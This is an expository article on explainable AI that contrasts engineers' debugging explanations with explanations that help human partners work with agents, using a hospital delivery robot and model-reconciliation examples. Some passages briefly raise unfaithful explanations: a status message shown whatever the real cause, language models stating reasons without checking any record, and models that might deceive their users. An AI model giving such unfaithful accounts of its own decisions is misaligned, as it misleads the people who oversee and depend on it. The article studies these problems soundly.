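# Explanations for Working with an AI Agent and Explanations for Debugging It

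## Explanations for fixing a model and explanations for working with an agent

Explainable AI is research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Most recent work concerns systems that learn from data, such as neural networks, whose inner workings consist of very many numbers that nobody can simply read. People want explanations of these systems for different reasons. An engineer may want to repair a system, while someone who works with it mostly wants to get the work done. An explanation that helps the engineer may be of little use to the person working with the system.

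Suppose a hospital has a robot that carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. One afternoon it skips its usual short corridor and takes a longer route through another wing. The engineer who maintains the robot finds the detour in a log the next morning. She asks which sensor reading or piece of software caused the detour, and whether it was a fault. If the camera reported an obstacle in an empty corridor, she needs to know that the camera was faulty and that the map and route planner were fine, because each would need a different repair.

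A nurse on the ward sees the same detour on a screen as it happens, while he waits for a delivery. He wants to know whether the robot is still coming to him, whether it has information about the corridor that he lacks, and whether he should wait or walk down to the pharmacy himself. He can't repair anything. Even with a correct account of how the camera affected the route, he still wouldn't know whether to wait or go.

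An *agent* is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a classifier only labels an input. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly broader definition, any artificial system that autonomously perceives and acts in an environment, but its examples are mostly software programs that book flights, buy groceries or run code.

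The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, write it as a mapping π: s → a, which gives an action a for every state s. They distinguish it from a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. In many current systems the policy is a neural network, and nobody has written out its rule explicitly.

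The nurse has a *mental model* of the robot, a working picture of how it behaves that he uses to predict what it will do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) takes the term from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who used it to mean an internal representation that people construct to understand and reason about the world. A mental model can be incomplete, and the nurse's might amount to "it takes the short corridor and arrives in four minutes".

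A *debugging explanation* helps an engineer find and repair a fault in a model. A *collaborative explanation* helps a human partner understand, predict and coordinate with an agent. Both definitions depend on how someone uses the explanation, so the same picture or sentence can in principle be either.

Either kind can also be false. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the behaviour. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, describe a closely related property, soundness, and a way to test it. If a bank's system gives lack of collateral as its reason for refusing a loan, and the applicant then produces collateral, the system should reverse the refusal. In the hospital, if the screen shows "corridor blocked", the robot should take the corridor once it is clear. A designer could make the screen show that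 message whenever the robot ran late, whatever the cause. The nurse would understand the message at once and might be satisfied with it, but it would be unfaithful.

### How a feature attribution works

A common tool for the engineer's question is *feature attribution*, which scores each part of an input by how much it affected the model's output. For an image, the scores can be shown by highlighting pixels or regions, which produces a *saliency map*. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) divides the many scoring methods into two groups. Some need only the model's inputs and outputs, such as LIME, which fits a simple stand-in model around a single case. Others use the network's internal quantities, such as its gradients.

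Perturbation is the easiest approach to understand. The engineer runs the model on the original input and records the output. She then changes one part of the input, for example by covering a patch of an image with grey or replacing a reading with a typical value. She runs the model again and records how much the output changed, then restores that part and moves on to the next. If f(x) is the output for the input x, and x′ᵢ is the same input with part i replaced, the score of part i is f(x) − f(x′ᵢ).

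Here is an invented example with three inputs. Let the robot's policy produce a number for "take the detour", and let the robot take the detour when that number is above 0.5. The inputs are c, which is 1 if the camera reports an obstacle and 0 if it doesn't; b, the battery charge as a fraction; and u, which is 1 for an urgent delivery. Suppose the policy happens to compute

f = 0.1 + 0.6c + 0.2b − 0.1u.

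A real network would have no such simple formula, but the method works without one because it only compares outputs. On the afternoon in question, c = 1, b = 0.9 and u = 1, so f = 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.18 − 0.1 = 0.78, and the robot turns away from the corridor.

| Input | Reading | Replacement | New output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera reports obstacle (c) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | +0.60 |
| Battery charge (b) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | +0.08 |
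| Urgent delivery (u) | 1 | 0 | 0.88 | −0.10 |

The camera contributed most to the detour. The full battery contributed a little, and the urgency of the delivery counted against the detour. If the input were a camera image, the engineer would do the same thing patch by patch, which takes a hundred extra runs for a ten-by-ten grid. She would then colour each patch by its score and lay the colours over the picture.

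The scores depend on choices that the finished map doesn't show. If the engineer had replaced the battery reading with 0.9, the robot's usual charge when it leaves the pharmacy, the reading's score would have been zero. Changing one part at a time can also miss a cause. If the robot had two cameras that both reported the obstacle, and the policy needed only one report, covering either camera alone would not change the output, so both would score zero even though together they caused the detour.

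Still, the engineer now knows where to look. She can't tell from the scores whether anything is wrong, since a real hospital bed in the corridor and a smear on the lens would both give +0.60, so she has to check the recorded image. The nurse would learn almost nothing from "camera, +0.60" but a good deal from "there is a bed in the corridor", which a designer could build from the same reading.

### Where the distinction comes from

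Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, gave the best-known statement of the distinction in his February 2018 presidential address to AAAI, the main American scientific society for AI. In the written version, *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), he complains that much of explainable AI is concerned with "debugging tools" for inscrutable representations rather than with helping people and AI collaborate. He is referring to what he calls pointing explanations, such as the marked region of a photograph that led a network to label it an Alaskan husky. To explain one decision in a long series this way, he says, one would have to point at regions of "space-time tubes", in effect at stretches of a recording.

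His own example is similar to the hospital robot. A robot searches a damaged building while its human commander stays outside, and both start with the same map. The robot finds debris on the shortest path. It can clear the debris and go the way the commander expects, which takes a lot of effort, or it can take another route and report that the shortest path is blocked. The report makes the new route look sensible by changing one item on the commander's map, without mentioning sensors or network weights. Kambhampati calls this *model reconciliation*, which means explaining a plan by correcting the beliefs that make it look wrong to the partner.

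*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) criticizes how earlier automated planners explained their plans. These planners are programs that work out a sequence of actions from an explicit description of the world, and they justified their plans in terms of their own descriptions, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". The paper accepts that this might be enough for an expert "debugger" who knows how the agent works internally, but not for people whose picture of the task differs from the agent's.

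In a later user study with the same main title, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues trace explanation in planning back to expert systems, the rule-based advisers of an earlier period of AI, and through the interactive planners that followed. They write that these techniques worked more as a debugging system for expert users than as everyday explanation, because they showed *how* an algorithm reached its decision, while an ordinary person would ask *why* it made that decision, given what it knew. Specialists could read the rules in those older programs, so the problem of explaining a decision to a partner predates opaque neural networks, although these networks made the engineer's problem much harder.

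In their 2020 survey, Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three audiences for explanations, namely the end user, the designer who supplies the description of the task, and the designer of the algorithm. Explanations of the algorithm's own steps, including perturbation saliency maps for a learned policy, serve only the algorithm's designer. End users do better with explanations in terms of the task. Some outputs are meant for engineers and not for end users. For example, a program can produce a formal certificate that no plan will solve a problem, which may be a large diagram that helps someone debug the system.

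All of this work comes from one circle of researchers, who also developed model reconciliation, so they already had a solution when they described the problem. It helps that others have made similar distinctions. Kim and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that traditional interpretability mostly treats explanation as a means to an outside goal, such as debugging or trust. They contrast "inspective" methods, which examine the model's internals, with "agentic" ones, in which a language model talks with a person and adapts to what that person seems to understand. Their distinction doesn't separate debugging from other uses, though, because they imagine agentic methods helping developers debug. They would keep inspective methods for models that might deceive their users.

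*Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) found that practitioners wanted explanations both for debugging models and for end users. Developers isolate bad cases, such as plainly irrelevant search results, and use explanation tools to find the root cause, while end users need reasons they can trust. Earlier surveys had found that developers used explanations mainly for their own diagnosis.

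### The two purposes compared

| | Debugging explanation | Collaborative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | An engineer or developer | Someone who shares a task with the agent or depends on its result |
| When | In testing, or after a failure | Before, during and after the task, often at a surprising action |
| About what | The input, component or step that produced the behaviour | The agent's goal, the information it acts on, its next actions and their side effects |
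| In which vocabulary | Features, weights, logs, search trees | The partner's own words for the task, such as corridors and deliveries |
| Time available | Often hours or days | Often seconds or minutes, in the middle of other work |
| What counts as success | The engineer finds the fault and the repair works | The partner predicts the agent correctly and acts well, which includes stepping in when it is wrong |

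The row on vocabulary reflects how much effort each person will make to understand the machine. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that debuggers have already invested effort in the system and are "willing to go into the land of the AI agents", so explanations for them can be harder to understand. For everyone else, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, want the system to explain itself in symbols that already mean something to the person, whatever representations it uses internally.

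Time may be the most underrated difference between working with an agent and debugging it. *Less Interaction But More Explanation* (2026) discusses ChatGPT's Agent mode, which displays its actions step by step as it carries out a task. There are too many steps for users to review, and the paper suggests that the burden may make people less inclined to oversee the agent. An engineer investigating a failure would want to see every step. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (2023) reports the same mismatch for older methods, since most techniques that explain a single output give far more detail than an end user needs. Sreedharan and colleagues also note that as people work with the same robot for longer, they understand it better, trust it more, and ask for fewer explanations. For example, a nurse who has seen a robot detour around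 parked beds twenty times may not want a message about the next detour.

According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), an explanation succeeds for an engineer who can then say "Now I know how to fix model f", and for a doctor who can finally trust a model to diagnose cancer. Trust alone seems too weak a test for a partner, however, since a doctor can come to trust a bad model. Kambhampati's phrase "debugging tool" describes what such tools are for, without indicating how well they work. The textbook reports no known successful commercial explanation tool specialised in debugging, and says that attribution does not always lead to a successful repair.

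Newer evidence suggests that feature attributions may be poor at diagnosing agents' failures. Chaduvula and colleagues compared them with execution traces, which are logs of an agent's actions, tool calls and observations. On ordinary classification tasks, the attributions ranked features consistently, with a correlation of 0.86 between rankings, where 1 would mean the same order every time. On two benchmarks for language-model agents, TAU-bench Airline and AssistantBench, attributions could show which kinds of behaviour, such as recovery from errors, were associated with success over many runs. They could not reliably show which requirement a particular failed run had violated, but a language model that read the trace and marked violations could. Losing track of the state of the task was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones, and was associated with a 49% lower probability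 of success.

The comparison is not entirely even, because the attributions here ranked broad categories of behaviour, which could hardly pick out one bad step, and the verdicts on the traces rest on a language model's judgement. Chaduvula and colleagues think that attributions for a single step can be informative, given the agent's state and the actions available to it. Still, *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that explaining one component can show why the agent chose an action at one moment but cannot account for the failure of the whole run. So even an engineer repairing an agent must ask the same questions as a partner working with it, namely what information it had at each step and what it did next.

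### Where the purposes overlap

Someone working with an agent also has to notice its errors. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that buys what looks like an overpriced part. The agent knew that the cheaper part would not fit, and the user did not. But the agent also failed to consider the user's budget. If it explained only that the cheaper part was incompatible, the explanation would be true but would make the purchase look better than it was. The user needs enough information to see both the reason for the purchase and the mistake.

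People who work with an AI system develop a sense of where it fails. Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), in *Human-AI Symbiosis*, describe this as a mental model of the system's error boundary, which people use to decide when to trust it. Designers can supply some of that knowledge directly. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how a model performs on particular groups of cases, so they know when to rely on it and when to override it. One such description would be "This robot often mistakes glass doors for obstacles." An engineer might discover this while debugging, and the nurse could use it the same day without repairing anything.

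Sometimes the person working with an agent also repairs it. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) builds on explanatory debugging, in which explanations help ordinary users find and correct a system's bugs themselves. Programmers who use an AI tool to look for security holes are also its end users. One practitioner in *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* said that detailed reasons for a warning help them tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms.

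Suppose the hospital robot's screen shows the nurse a message that a bed is blocking the short corridor, but he looks round the corner and finds the corridor empty. He has caught the camera fault before the engineer has opened her log. He could do this because the message was specific enough for him to check and was based on the reading that determined the robot's route. If the message had been "Rerouting for efficiency", he would have had nothing to check and would have kept waiting.

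## Theory: what people ask of a partner's actions

When a colleague arrives late and someone asks why, he might say that he wanted to drop off a patient's chart first, or that he thought the lift was out of order. Both answers give his reasons. If he says he tripped on the stairs, he gives a cause but not a reason, since he didn't choose to trip. The psychologist Bertram Malle built a theory of everyday explanation on this difference. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things and judged Malle's theory the most mature account of how they explain behaviour. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI had relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good.

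### Reasons and causes

According to Malle, people first decide whether someone acted intentionally. If not, they look only for causes, such as a slippery stair. If the act was intentional, they can use three kinds of explanation. A *reason explanation* gives the desires and beliefs that led the person to act. A *causal history* explanation gives the background to those reasons, such as a personality trait ("he never trusts lifts"), which the person need not have had in mind. An *enabling factor* explains how the person managed to do it, but not why they tried ("he had a key to the stairwell").

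The hospital robot's detour fits this scheme fairly well. "It is taking insulin to ward 4, and its map shows the short corridor as blocked" is a reason explanation. "It always picks the route with the shortest expected delay" gives causal history, and Miller compares a planner's fixed preference for low cost to a personality trait. "The lens was smeared" is a plain cause. The smear made the map wrong, and the wrong map made the robot turn, so the engineer and the nurse are asking about different steps in the same causal chain.

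The word "why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", as the philosopher Daniel Dennett puts it. Miller borrows Dennett's example that planets are round because of physics, while ball bearings are round because their designers had a purpose for them. A feature attribution is an answer to "how come?".

People also leave out reasons the listener can infer. In experiments by Kashima and colleagues, which Miller reviews, people preferred to explain actions by desires, and left out beliefs that were clear from the listener's point of view. The nurse already knows what the robot is for but can't see its map, so the robot's explanation should mention its belief.

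### Why this rather than that

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) notes that people tend to ask for an explanation when something surprises them. They have in mind an alternative that they expected. *Explainable AI* (2017) writes the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the *foil*, is what the person expected. The answer only has to give the difference between P and Q, so an explainer can give a complete answer without listing, or even knowing, every cause of P.

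The answer depends on the foil. If the nurse asks why the robot took the long route rather than the short corridor, the answer is that the bed is blocking the corridor. If he means "rather than waiting for someone to move the bed", the answer is that the delivery is urgent. If he means "rather than calling a porter", the answer may be that the robot has no way to call one. But people often leave out the foil and ask only "Why did it go that way?" Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil, so that a patient who asks about a diagnosis of glaucoma gets a comparison with typical people who don't have it. For the robot, the default would be its usual route. Sreedharan and colleagues go further and let the foil be any plan that seems possible given the person's understanding of the task.

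*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could deal with contrast anyway. Even if he is right, the foil still helps a designer choose which causes to report, since every event has far too many to report them all. Some experimental evidence supports this. Chin-Parker and Cantelon, whose study Miller describes, asked some people to describe a set of robots and others to explain why each robot belonged to its category. Those who described the robots listed many more features, while those who explained picked out the features that distinguished one category from another.

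Miller calls this habit *selection*, in which people give one or two causes and treat them as the explanation. He quotes the philosopher Hanson's example of a road death. A physician would say the cause was haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner tall shrubbery at the turning. All four can be right, and each picks the cause that matters for their own work, much as the engineer and the nurse would.

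### Grice's maxims

Selection also depends on what the listener already knows. Slugoski and colleagues gave people a police report about George, who had assaulted someone in a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to another person. The listener supposedly knew about George, about the fight, or about neither. Miller reports that people changed their explanations to fit the listener, picking unusual factors that they thought the listener hadn't heard about.

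The psychologist Denis Hilton concluded from results like these that explaining is a kind of conversation and follows its rules. He took the rules from the philosopher Paul Grice, who thought that people in a cooperative conversation observe four *maxims*:

- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the other person needs, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
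- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

For a machine's explanations, the maxim of quality is close to a requirement of faithfulness. The maxims of quantity and relation limit what a screen should show and rule out most of what an engineer would want to see there.

Irrelevant information can waste people's time and also make them give less weight to relevant information. In an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, people predicted the grades of a student called David, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared when the experimenters said that they had picked the details at random, so people had apparently assumed that anyone who mentions a detail has a reason to. If the hospital screen adds the robot's wheel temperature to "bed in corridor", the nurse might give less weight to the bed. This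 is a guess from a study of students' grades, though, and people may not assume that there is a reason for everything a status screen displays.

### What a team has to share

Research on teams is also relevant because the nurse and the robot share a task. Its central idea is the *shared mental model*, the overlap in what team members understand about the task and about each other. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 paper by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues that brought together the early work on this idea. Later researchers often divide the model into *taskwork* and *teamwork*. Taskwork covers goals, procedures, equipment and constraints, for example that the insulin must arrive before lunch. Teamwork covers roles, expertise and capabilities, for example that the nurse can push a bed aside and the robot can't. Team members don't need identical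 knowledge, as long as they know which of them knows what.

Lindley and colleagues also studied two teams that use AI agents, with four and seven participants, and their own working group. In the scientific team, an agent asked structured questions before it began an analysis, and one question drew three different answers from three team members. Members of the machine-learning team thought they shared an objective but had different ideas of what would count as success, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. In the working group's own project folder, goal files went out of date while agents kept consulting them first. These are small qualitative cases, and the researchers say nobody has yet tested the framework they drew from them. But the stale goal files suggest that a partner needs to know both the agent's goal and whether it is still the team's goal.

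Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, set out what people need from each other in *joint activity*, by which they mean coordinated action by several participants. They list four requirements:

- A *Basic Compact*, which is an agreement, often unspoken, to work towards shared goals, to repair misunderstandings and to give a signal before dropping out.
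- *Mutual predictability*, because nobody can plan their own part without a fair idea of what the others will do.
- *Mutual directability*, the ability to change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change.
- *Common ground*, the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the participants share.

Partners have to maintain common ground. During an Army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, an important event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander telephoned one of his staff to make sure the man had seen it, because the display didn't show who had.

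Their paper argues from experience and earlier studies and reports no new experiment. It describes airline pilots who wondered what their flight computers were doing, why, and what they would do next. When ice on a wing made the lift uneven, the automation would correct for it without alerting the crew until it was near the limit of what it could correct, so the crew might have to take over late and unprepared. Klein and colleagues conclude that agents must make their targets, states, capacities, intentions and upcoming actions obvious to the people who work with them. Fixed alarms don't solve the problem, because they tend to go off too early or too late. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that people should be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it.

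*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines how well people and current AI systems build common ground. The study paired 40 people with the language model GPT-4.1 on a puzzle. One partner, the Helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had 24 pieces to choose from but couldn't see the target. People played either role, and in half of the pairs the Helper received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move.

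Pairs with the shared view matched the target significantly more often. But neither group became more accurate over the four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept returning. In earlier studies, human pairs who lost a shared view talked more to make up for it. The pairs without a shared view in this study didn't, and they asked for fewer clarifications and made fewer repairs. One person without the shared view asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", and the model replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. Even with the shared view, one person had to tell the model to rotate the same piece in two successive puzzles.

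The study had no human pairs of its own for comparison and only ten people in each combination of role and view. It tested only GPT-4.1, which was no longer new (the researchers used GPT-5.2 to label the messages), so Poelitz and colleagues limit their findings to that model. The study also provides little evidence about explanation, since the partners were solving a puzzle and had no surprising decisions to account for. It does support the value of letting each partner see the current state of the work.

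### Three levels of awareness

The pilots' three questions closely match a standard analysis of *situation awareness* by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) quotes her 1995 definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. Each level builds on the one below.

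Sanneman and Shah turned the levels into a framework for explainable AI. In the account that *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) gives, users need to know what decision the system made, why it made that decision, and what it will decide in a similar situation later. Applied to the hospital robot, this gives the nurse one question at each level:

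1. Perception: "Which way is the robot going?"
2. Comprehension: "Why did it turn away from the short corridor?"
3. Projection: "Will it take the long way on the next delivery too?"

Other researchers fill in the levels differently. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) puts the state of the world at the first level, the agent's decision-making at the second, and whatever helps the user predict its behaviour at the third. Experimenters can then write quiz questions for each level. *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* (2021) labels the levels "What?", "Why?" and "What if?". Researchers disagree about what the person should be aware of. Endsley was writing about the surroundings, but Sanneman and Shah's version replaces them with the machine's decision. A nurse could answer all three of the questions above and still not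 know that a patient's bed has been in the corridor for an hour.

### What a partner needs to know

Taken together, this research gives a list of seven things that a partner may need from an agent.

| What the partner needs | The nurse's question | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What is it trying to do, and is that still what we want? | Malle's reason explanations; Lindley and colleagues on stale goals |
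| Current step | What is it doing now? | Endsley's perception; Christoffersen and Woods |
| Next step | Where will it go after this? | Endsley's projection; mutual predictability in Klein and colleagues |
| Relevant beliefs | What is on its map that I can't see? | Malle's reason explanations; common ground |
| Reason against the expected alternative | Why not the short corridor? | Contrastive explanation in Miller |
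| Confidence and limits | How reliable is the arrival time, and what can't it handle? | Klein and colleagues on limits; the teamwork half of shared mental models |
| What would change the plan | If I move the bed, will it turn back? | Directability; the "What if?" level in *Towards an Explanation Space to Align Humans and Explainable-AI Teamwork* |

None of these sources proposes or tests the whole list. Some of it rests on experiments in which people explained other people's behaviour, and some on what engineers and psychologists saw in cockpits and command posts. The entry on confidence has the weakest support. Klein and colleagues ask agents to signal when they are near their limits, which isn't the same as showing a percentage, and Miller finds that statistical explanations don't satisfy people unless they include a cause. "70% likely to arrive by noon" would help the nurse decide whether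 to wait, but he would probably still ask what might go wrong.

A screen that showed all seven answers at once would break the maxim of quantity. It makes more sense for an agent to have the answers ready and give one or two, chosen to suit the task. Broekens and colleagues wrote programs that explained an agent's action by its goal, by the condition that made the action possible, or by the action that would come next. Miller reports that people preferred the goal when a single action would achieve it, and that in longer sequences they also valued hearing the next step. A robot halfway through a long round should probably mention its next stop, while one that only needs to open a door can just give its goal.

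The list also covers only what the agent tells the person. Klein and colleagues want the agent to keep track of the person's intentions too, and Lindley and colleagues complain that explainable AI usually leaves this out. If the robot's schedule assumes that the nurse will be at the ward desk at noon, that assumption is one of the "relevant beliefs" he would most like to see.

### Does the agent really have intentions?

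Several entries in the table use words such as "goal" and "belief", which people normally use to describe each other. These words may describe something in the machine, or they may only make the explanation more comfortable for the listener.

Listeners are comfortable with explanations that refer to intentions. In 1944 Heider and Simmel showed people a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller agrees with de Graaf and Malle that people will expect explanations of machines in these terms. The shapes had no intentions, so the viewers' descriptions show only how readily people talk this way.

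Words like "believes" and "wants" are close to literal for some machines. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes agents whose programmers gave them explicit lists of beliefs, desires and intentions. The program uses these lists to choose an action and logs them, so a second program can later pick out the entries that led to the action. For such a robot, "it believed the corridor was blocked" describes a log entry that an engineer can look up.

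A neural network that has learned its policy has no such list. But Heider offers another way to give "goal" a definite meaning. An agent with a goal will try other means when something blocks the first. In an example that Miller takes from the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, Romeo climbs or knocks down a wall that separates him from Juliet. Iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at the wall. On this view, anyone can find out whether the hospital robot is "trying to reach ward 4" by blocking its route with a few parked beds and seeing whether it tries another way.

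Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, works with a definition in a similar spirit. Her paper is a three-page summary of doctoral research for AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, and it reports no study with users. The method starts from recordings of an agent's behaviour and counts how often it takes action a in state s, and how often that leads to state s′:

P(s′, a | s) = P(a | s) × P(s′ | s, a)

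The researcher then proposes a desire, such as "dock in the charging bay". The agent's *intention* in a given state is the probability that it will fulfil this desire, added up over every path that ends in the bay. She and her colleagues applied this to recordings of real driving to produce explanations, for example that a car stopped because it had a high intention to avoid collisions.

Montese points out that this measure can give the same score to an agent that could do more to fulfil a desire and one that is already doing all it can. In an invented example, one robot heads for its charging bay half the times it could and docks successfully in 90% of those attempts, so its intention is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Another robot heads there every time, but a faulty door lets it dock in only 45% of attempts, so its intention is 1 × 0.45 = 0.45. To separate these cases, she adds a *potential intention*,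 the highest score the agent could reach by always choosing the best actions for that desire. This is 0.9 for the first robot and 0.45 for the second.

The correction doesn't seem to remove another difficulty. If every route to the wards passes the coffee machine, the hospital robot will have a high intention to visit it, provided that someone proposes that desire. The number summarises what the robot tends to do, which is useful for prediction, but it doesn't establish that the robot chose the route because of the coffee machine. A designer would have to move the machine to find out.

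The main worry about anthropomorphism is that listeners will assume more than they are told. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by asking what they would think in his place, and Klein and colleagues warn that this usually fails with machines. A nurse who reads that the robot "wants to get the insulin to ward 4" may assume that it would also tell someone if it dropped the insulin. People's judgements about intentions also shift for reasons that have little to do with the agent. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe, which Miller describes, a company chairman approves a programme for profit and says he doesn't care about its effect on the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said that he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, only 23% said that he had helped it intentionally. If people judge machines in the same way, they will be more likely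 to think that a robot meant to block a fire exit than that it meant to hold a door open.

Lindley and colleagues deal with the problem in a footnote. When they write that an agent "understands" something, they mean only the information it keeps and the actions it produces. That is sensible in a research paper, but a nurse reading a screen doesn't see the footnote.

Agents that run on language models are a harder case, because they produce sentences about their own intentions whether or not anyone has built a log of their goals. Miller assumed that an agent explaining its own decision would be certain of the causes. That is true of a planner that reads its own log, but a language model can write "I chose this route because the corridor was blocked" without consulting any record of how it chose. Signs of common ground can be misleading in the same way. Poelitz and colleagues note that a model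 can repeat its partner's words because of how it handles language, even when the two share no plan. Montese doubts that such models can give reliable explanations by purpose, because they learn to predict the next word and not what language means. That conclusion seems premature, since knowing how a network was trained doesn't tell us what it does with an instruction to deliver insulin. But a sentence about an intention is more useful to the nurse if someone has tested it against the agent's behaviour.

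## Theory: explanation as correcting a partner's picture of the agent

In 2017 Chakraborti and colleagues described model reconciliation precisely enough for a program to work out which of a partner's beliefs to correct.

### Three models and a definition

This theory comes from automated planning, where a *model* describes the current situation, the goal and the available actions. For each action, the model specifies what must be true beforehand, what the action changes, and its cost.

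Explaining a plan involves three such models:

- R, the agent's own model, which it uses to choose a plan.
- H, the human's model of the agent, meaning what the human takes the agent's situation, goal and actions to be.
- Ĥ, the agent's estimate of H. The agent can't look inside anyone's head, so it has to work with this estimate.

*Human-Aware Planning Revisited* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati) also gives the agent a model of what the human can do, which the agent needs when the two divide up the work.

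Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π according to a model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent chooses a plan that is cheapest in R. If some other plan is cheaper in H, the human will wonder why the agent didn't choose that one. An explanation E is a set of corrections to Ĥ, each of which brings one item into line with R. It is *complete* if no other plan looks better after the corrections:

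C(π, Ĥ + E) = C*(Ĥ + E)

The smallest set of corrections that achieves this is a *minimally complete explanation*. By design, it can leave the human with some wrong beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues compare this to students learning Newton's physics at school and Einstein's at college.

### A worked example

In an invented version of Kambhampati's rescue example, a robot has to reach an injured person while the commander outside the building follows its progress on an old map. She thinks route A takes 10 minutes, route C takes 12 and route B takes 14, so she expects the robot to take A. In fact, A would take 18 minutes because the robot would have to clear rubble, and a locked door blocks C, so the robot takes B. Its battery is also lower than she believes, but it has enough charge for the job.

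There are three differences between her model and the robot's, and so eight possible sets of corrections:

| Corrections | A | B | C | Best route in her corrected model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | 12 | A |
| A is blocked | 18 | 14 | 12 | C |
| C is locked | 10 | 14 | none | A |
| Battery is low | 10 | 14 | 12 | A |
| A is blocked, battery is low | 18 | 14 | 12 | C |
| C is locked, battery is low | 10 | 14 | none | A |
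| A is blocked, C is locked | 18 | 14 | none | B |
| All three | 18 | 14 | none | B |

To show the commander that B is the best route, the robot has to say both that A is blocked and that C is locked. If it reports only that A is blocked, the commander will expect it to take C and will be surprised again. The robot can leave out the battery, which doesn't change the order of the routes.

A program finds this answer by searching over models, starting from Ĥ. It makes one correction at a time and runs the planner on each corrected model. It tries smaller sets of corrections before larger ones and stops at the first model in which the robot's plan is optimal. To save time, it first tries corrections that affect either the robot's plan or the plan the human would currently expect.

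There are quicker rules, but they work less well. The robot could send every difference between the models, which always gives a complete explanation but may be very long. Or it could send only the differences that concern the actions in its plan. In the rescue case, the plan uses only route B and the commander is already right about B, so the robot would tell her nothing about A or C.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested the search on standard planning problems, where they made the "human" model by randomly deleting conditions and effects from the robot's model. In four problems about stacking blocks, the two models differed in ten places, and the smallest complete explanations had two or three corrections. In four delivery problems with five differences, the explanations needed four or all five corrections. The search slows quickly as differences accumulate, because each one doubles the number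 of possible models. On one of the blocks problems, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten, which is too long for a commander waiting for an answer.

There may also be several smallest explanations. Suppose rubble blocks A near the entrance and the floor has collapsed further along. Either problem alone would make A slower than B, so the search treats the two corrections as equal, but the commander may much prefer to hear about the floor. A version of the group's survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), cites evidence that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

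### Explanations that later news can undo

Suppose the commander has two more facts wrong. She thinks that clearing the rubble on A would take 5 minutes, when it would take 8, and she doesn't know that a flooded stretch adds 2 minutes to B. The robot sends the same explanation as before. She now puts A at 15 minutes and B at 14, and agrees with the robot. Then a firefighter tells her about the flood. She raises her estimate for B to 16 minutes, so A looks better again. The robot still made the right choice, since A really takes 18 minutes, but its explanation no longer leads her to agree.

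A *monotonic* explanation remains valid after any further true correction. The smallest one here adds a third item, that clearing the rubble takes 8 minutes. The commander then puts A at 18 minutes, and B is faster whether or not she hears about the flood. To find such an explanation, the program starts from R instead and puts the human's errors back in, looking for the largest set of errors that does no harm in any combination. Here those errors are the flood and the battery, and the explanation corrects all the others.

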